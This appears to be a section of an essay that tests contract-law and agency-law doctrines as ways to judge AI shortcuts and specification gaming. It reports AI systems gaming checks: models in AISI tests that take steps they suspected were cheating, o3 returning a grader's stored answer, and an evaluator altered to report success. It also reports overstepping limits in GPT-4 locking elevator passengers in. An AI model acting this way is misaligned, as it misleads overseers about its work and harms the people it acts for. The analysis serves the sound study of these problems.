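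The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A finance manager loses nothing by telling a coding agent exactly what she wants, although evaluators still have to keep some tests hidden. But training can produce behavior that looks much like a calculated breach. In AISI's tests, for example, models considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

AI systems also have no court to settle disputes over their work. A judge is independent, hears both sides and gives reasons, whereas a requester who rejects an AI system's work is deciding their own case. A developer can also use that rejection in training, which changes how the system behaves in future. If a judge wrongly calls a builder's shortcut a breach, one builder loses money, but if a developer trains a model on the same mistake, the model can learn to avoid good shortcuts on other tasks too.

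*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives contracts a larger role than guiding such verdicts. It proposes governing AI agents through them, "removing any dependence on AI agent benevolence or preference". That can work only if something outside the agent enforces the terms, such as software that blocks a forbidden payment. This enforcement doesn't help much with a shortcut no one foresaw, because no one will have written software to block it.

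### Is a reward function an offer of a prize?

A reward function may look more like a public offer than a negotiated contract. The Minneapolis store that advertised $1 fur coats did not negotiate with anyone, and Lefkowitz won his case by meeting the advertised terms. A designer who writes a reward function also sets the terms in advance, and any behavior that meets them earns the reward, even if the designer would have excluded it.

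But a contestant can read an offer and use knowledge of the world to interpret it. John Leonard lost because a reasonable viewer would have known that PepsiCo wasn't selling a fighter jet. The program that steered a burning boat around a lagoon had no such knowledge. PepsiCo could also return Leonard's check, whereas a reward function issues rewards automatically, often thousands of times, before anyone reviews the behavior. Unlike a prize, a reward also changes the system that receives it, making it more likely to repeat what it did. Designers use rewards to shape the system's behavior, without promising it anything.

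A program that learns only from a score never reads an offer, so it has neither accepted one nor broken a promise. The prize comparison fits a benchmark better, because a language model can read the rules before it starts. A language model in training usually reads a prompt too. In that case, the prompt is the request, the reward function only grades the result, and the six steps apply as usual.

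### Why optimizers find so many gaps

Contract law can tolerate imperfect drafting partly because people seldom search very hard for gaps. A builder thinks of a few ways to save money and then gets on with the job. Training searches on a different scale. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 stumbles on a gap in the specification. The chance that at least one of n attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

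For a builder who considers ten routes, the chance is about 0.1 percent. For a training run of 100,000 attempts, it is 99.995 percent.

Training then reinforces whatever scored well. Suppose that exploiting the gap always succeeds, honest work succeeds half the time, and each round of training repeats the successful attempts in proportion to how often they occurred. The odds of exploitation against honest work double every round. If they start at about 1 to 10,000, exploitation overtakes honest work in the fourteenth round and accounts for 62 percent of attempts. If honest work succeeds only one time in ten, the odds rise tenfold each round and are even after four rounds. Real training is messier than this invented example, but the example shows how rare accidental behavior can become common, and why this can happen faster on hard tasks.

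Greater ability can make the problem worse. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites 2022 research in which more capable agents often earned higher scores from a faulty reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. In some cases, real performance fell sharply once ability passed a threshold. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a common pattern in which designers leave out something they care about and the system finds a solution that sets it "to an extreme value".

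This weakens one argument for literal reading. Lord Hoffmann thought that if a document doesn't provide for an event, the usual inference is that nothing is to happen. That inference is sensible for an occasional surprise, but when a search has turned up thousands, the requester's silence about one of them is poor evidence of consent. The best of 100,000 attempts also deserves more suspicion than a builder's first idea, because the search selected it for its score.

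The same kind of search that finds gaps in a specification also finds good surprises, such as the design that delighted Mario Krenn. A designer who orders 100,000 attempts should expect some to find gaps, but can close a gap and run the search again, which is an advantage over people who sign 99-year leases. Designers therefore have good reason to inspect what a search produces before relying on it, but not to presume that every unforeseen route is a violation.

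### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

When nothing else resolves an ambiguity, courts sometimes choose the meaning less favorable to the party who wrote the words. This rule, called contra proferentem, protects people who had to accept standard terms, such as buyers of insurance, and gives drafters a reason to write clearly.

Applied to a prompt, contra proferentem would resolve every remaining doubt against the user who wrote it and in favor of the AI system, which doesn't need the protection. The rule also gives drafters an incentive to write clearly, but users mostly have that incentive already, since they suffer when an unclear prompt produces the wrong result. In training, the rule could do harm, because a system rewarded whenever the wording is arguable will learn to look for arguable wording. Arbel and Hoffman, discussing contracts that AI agents draft, include contra proferentem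 among the tools that presuppose a human principal.

Contra proferentem makes more sense between people. It can help decide who should bear the loss from a misunderstanding, but it's a bad guide to what the AI system should have done. If an airline's policy is ambiguous and a customer has already flown on a changed ticket, the airline should bear the cost because it wrote the policy. Likewise, a developer whose published principles have two plausible readings shouldn't blame an operator for relying on one of them.

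Courts have other ways to deal with a tie. Rane describes *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a dispute over a contract for cotton on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, each party claimed to have meant a different one, and the court declined to enforce the contract. In a later American case, a buyer thought "chicken" meant young birds suitable for broiling, while the seller thought it meant any chicken. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, explains that the court found evidence on both sides and ruled against the buyer, who had to prove the narrower meaning and hadn't.

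The chicken case is the better model for deciding whether an AI system committed a violation, because whoever alleges a violation should have to prove it. *Raffles* is more useful for deciding what to do next. If two readings are equally reasonable, the requester should say which one they want before anyone treats the job as finished.

The drafter is sometimes an AI system, as when an agent running a large job writes instructions for other agents. The person who ordered the work may never see those instructions. Arbel and Hoffman warn that text produced this way no longer records a human bargain. They suggest that courts may have to look to the principal's own instructions, with the prompt as "the new parol evidence", meaning evidence from outside the written contract. A helper agent's literal compliance with a badly written subtask therefore shouldn't excuse the team of agents if the result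 defeats what the person originally asked for.

### Agency law as a rival

The law of agency governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers and company directors. A builder promises a result and may look after his own interests while producing it, whereas an agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Instructions to an agent are as incomplete as contracts, and Sitkoff (2013) considers restricting the agent's discretion an inadequate solution.

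Kolt describes how the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law, deals with gaps in a principal's instructions. An agent must use the principal's words and actions to infer, "in a reasonable manner", what the principal wants. Agents may take steps that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, but must sometimes ask for clarification. They must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know, and may not support an adverse party in a transaction connected with their work. An agent interprets instructions in light of the principal's present wishes, while a court interprets a contract as of the day the parties made it.

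DeMott (2014), in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, ties how an agent interprets instructions to its duty of loyalty. An agent is a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first, so it may not "exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities" in the instructions for its own benefit, or a third party's, without the principal's consent. Because the landlord in *Arnold* was entitled to profit from the lease, he could insist on a service charge that had become absurd. An agent managing the holiday park for the tenants could not have used unclear instructions from them to enrich himself.

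DeMott's rule concerns gaps exploited for somebody's benefit, so it is narrower than the ban on specification gaming it resembles. It is hard to say who benefited, for example, when o3 returned the grader's stored answer. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but adds that they can fail their users in other ways, such as using confidential information for marketing, and that the companies developing the most advanced agents seek profits. The duty of loyalty suits such conflicts. For most shortcuts, the duty to infer reasonably what the principal wants is more useful, since it applies whatever the agent's motive.

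Nay suggests putting the fiduciary duty into the instruction itself. In an invented example, a client asks an AI adviser to optimize her wealth for retirement, and it takes enormous risks because they increase her expected wealth. The designers change the goal to maximizing the probability of a comfortable minimum, but the adviser then makes her rich only on paper, with assets whose price would collapse if she sold them. In the third version, the client adds "and serve as a fiduciary to me". Nay argues that this short phrase conveys a great deal because courts have judged the conduct of so many alleged fiduciaries.

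Nay also tested how well language models recognize fiduciary duties, using thousands of labels derived from American court opinions. OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 was 78 percent accurate, while a model from 2020 was 27 percent accurate, which was worse than guessing. Current models would probably score higher. But a model can recognize a standard without following it, and short instructions not to cheat barely affected o3. A request to act as a fiduciary might work better because it has more content, but Nay's test didn't measure how the models would act.

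### Where the verdicts differ

The two bodies of law agree about tampering. They differ mainly over routes that are permissible because of what the words literally allow or leave out:

| Case | Contract law | Agency law |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator altered to report success | Violation | Breach |
| Sales report served from a cache | Legitimate | Permitted, with a duty to explain any effect she would care about |
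| Easy answer to a misprinted Erdős problem | Satisfies the words, though the system should mention the flaw | Must mention the flaw or ask which problem to solve |
| Cabin upgrade by the airline's agent | Legitimate, narrowly | Doubtful unless the airline approves |
| Cabin upgrade by the customer's agent | Legitimate | What loyalty calls for |

The airline ticket case shows the clearest disagreement. Under contract law, the upgrade was defensible because the policy allowed each step. A human ticket agent who suspected that the airline would object couldn't rely on the policy alone, and one who coached customers to get around a fare rule would come close to siding with them against the airline. The model should have asked the airline first. If the same model were the customer's travel assistant, it would owe loyalty to the customer, and finding the upgrade would be good service.

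Agency law also handles outdated instructions better than contract law does. Suppose a shop instructs its AI purchasing agent to order 500 cardboard boxes every Monday, and later tells it that the shop will close on Friday. A supplier with a fixed contract could deliver the next batch and bill the shop, but the shop's own agent should ask before ordering more.

A defender of the contract approach can answer that looking to the principal's wishes gives a dissatisfied requester too much power. It may also encourage overreach, as when GPT-4 locked two elevator passengers in for their own safety. Agency lawyers can partly reply that an agent can infer those wishes only from what the principal has made known. But an agent that has to infer more can get more wrong. Arbel and Hoffman also point out that agency law can attribute an agent's acts to a principal but doesn't explain what a clause means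 if the principal never read or considered it.

Agency law also doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. Riedl and Desai point out that it disciplines agents by making them liable for misbehavior. Kolt notes that the Restatement requires an agent to have legal capacity. He also doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work as usual on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

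Whether to apply agency law or contract law should depend on the system's relationship with its user. An assistant that works continuously for one person, with access to their accounts and messages, resembles an agent and should check with that person before taking a doubtful route. A system that delivers one finished program resembles a contractor. Contract law is also better than agency law at valuing work that is nearly right.

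### When operator and user disagree

Loyalty is simplest when an agent has one principal, but a deployed model may answer to its developer, its operator and its user. If two principals want opposite things, an agent can't give undivided loyalty to both. Human agents can have several principals too, and Kolt quotes the Restatement's warning that some common arrangements are ambiguous and that the same person may take on different roles as a transaction proceeds.

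Developers have written rules for such conflicts. Kolt and colleagues write that OpenAI's specification for ChatGPT ranks rules in a "chain of command", and that Anthropic revised its constitution for Claude partly because the original gave little guidance on conflicting values. They think difficult questions about priority remain.

This is easier to handle in contract law because a party can owe different things to different people at the same time. Suppose a store tells its shopping assistant to recommend the store's own brand, and a customer asks for the cheapest suitable kettle. The store can have its kettle shown first, but the assistant may not call it the cheapest if it isn't. Agency law leads to much the same result. Kolt notes that agents must be honest with third parties as well as with their principals, so the assistant must be honest with the customer even though it owes loyalty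 to the store. A customer may not realize that the assistant works for the store, so the store should make this clear.

### A reasonable person or a reasonable machine

Rane argues that AI researchers should adopt the law's reasonable person as an explicit goal. Unlike a list of rules, the standard covers situations that nobody listed. It also doesn't depend on what people usually do. Rane observes that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person wouldn't take that risk. By the same reasoning, a model's cheating isn't excused even if every other leading model cheats.

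Step one left open whether the reasonable reader of a request should be a person or a comparable AI system. A request should be read as a reasonable person would read it. If other models set the standard, a bad habit common to all of them would count as reasonable. Requesters also write in human language and expect it to be understood the way people usually understand it.

A model's actual abilities should set the standard for what it ought to have noticed, much as the law expects more of a surgeon than of a passerby giving first aid. A person might fairly overlook a warning on page 600 of a manual, but a model that can search the whole manual in seconds has less excuse for missing it.

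Rane doubts that we can yet infer what a language model means the way a court infers what the parties to a contract mean. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer argued that her agent, Wood, had never promised to market her designs. Cardozo held that the promise was implied, which he could infer because he understood why two people would make such a deal.

This problem is less serious for judging shortcuts than it seems. The request usually comes from a person, whose aims others can infer in the ordinary way. A model's own statements can be judged by how a reasonable reader would understand them, whatever the model intended. *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), another of Rane's cases, held that even an offer made as a joke can bind the speaker if the other party reasonably took it seriously. The same test can be applied to a coding agent's report that all tests pass.

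### Code as the whole agreement

Some supporters of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, reject all this interpretation. They hold that the code is the whole agreement, so the parties have accepted whatever the program permits. Applied to AI, this view would make any route that passes the tests legitimate. Grimmelmann's simple example of a smart contract is a vending machine that releases a packet of sweets when someone inserts $1.50. More elaborate ones run on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single person controls.

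Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, writes that supporters of smart contracts hope to avoid drafting costs, court intervention, opportunism and ambiguous language. Electronic data interchange, a technology from the 1970s, had raised similar hopes. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, considers smart contracts a new form of self-help that courts and legislatures shouldn't discourage. Klass found scholars divided over whether a smart contract's code is comparable to a written contract.

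A fund called The DAO tested the idea in 2016. It ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and its investors were to vote on what to finance. A written notice stated that the terms were in the code and that no other document could add obligations "beyond those set forth in The DAO's code". Someone then used a bug to move about $60 million of ether, Ethereum's currency, to a contract only they controlled.

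On the code-only view, this was a legitimate shortcut because the code allowed it and the notice excluded unstated obligations in very strong terms. An implied term against draining the fund would be hard to reconcile with Lord Simon's fifth condition, consistency with the express terms. Most Ethereum users nevertheless rejected the result and changed the blockchain to return the investors' money. A minority thought this contradicted the spirit of smart contracts and kept the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the transfer still stands.

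Grimmelmann's main point is that a program has no meaning until people agree on how to run it. The programming language Python evaluates 3/2 as 1 in version 2.7.15 and as 1.5 in version 3.7.1. The DAO's agreement was meant to exclude everything except code, but it still depended on a fact outside the code. Its notice referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and after that blockchain split in two, it was unclear which one the notice meant.

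People also have to interpret a rule when they turn it into code. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

Supporters of the code-only view can reply that the split was political. The majority used its power to rewrite the record, which doesn't show what the investors had agreed to. Grimmelmann accepts that a program on a given system is far more definite than ordinary language, and that writing one can force people to work out what they want. If people knowingly choose that certainty, bugs included, they have some claim to it.

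A few AI tasks do work this way. Researchers who compare algorithms by their Atari scores may want only the score, and so may the organizers of a contest for the shortest program that passes certain tests. But we know this from the setting and from what the organizers announced, so even here the code isn't the whole agreement. Most people who give a coding agent tests haven't announced that passing them is all they want.

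### What survives of each doctrine

Literal reading is justified partly by fairness to the other party, who was entitled to trust the text. That reason doesn't apply when the other party is an AI system with nothing to lose, but it does when people have relied on the words, as an airline's customers do. The worry that interpreters guess badly at purposes also still applies. The main reason for purposive reading is that nobody can foresee everything, and large-scale search makes that reason stronger for AI systems than for ordinary contracts.

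Judges hesitate to imply terms because a new term can disadvantage a party who agreed to the contract without it. An AI system loses nothing this way, so a little less caution is needed. Fair notice still matters, because a system can only respect limits it can infer, and its developer or operator may be harmed if a requester invents a limit afterwards. Implied terms also save people from writing everything down, which is more useful when a system can try thousands of ways to do a task. Implied terms should still have to be obvious or necessary, because that requirement leaves room for legitimate shortcuts.

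Substantial performance loses the most when applied to AI systems, because its main purpose is to protect the performer's pay, which matters only where a vendor charges for each completed job. The doctrine is still useful for measuring a shortfall by how much it harms the requester, and for tolerating small defects in work that is hard to undo.
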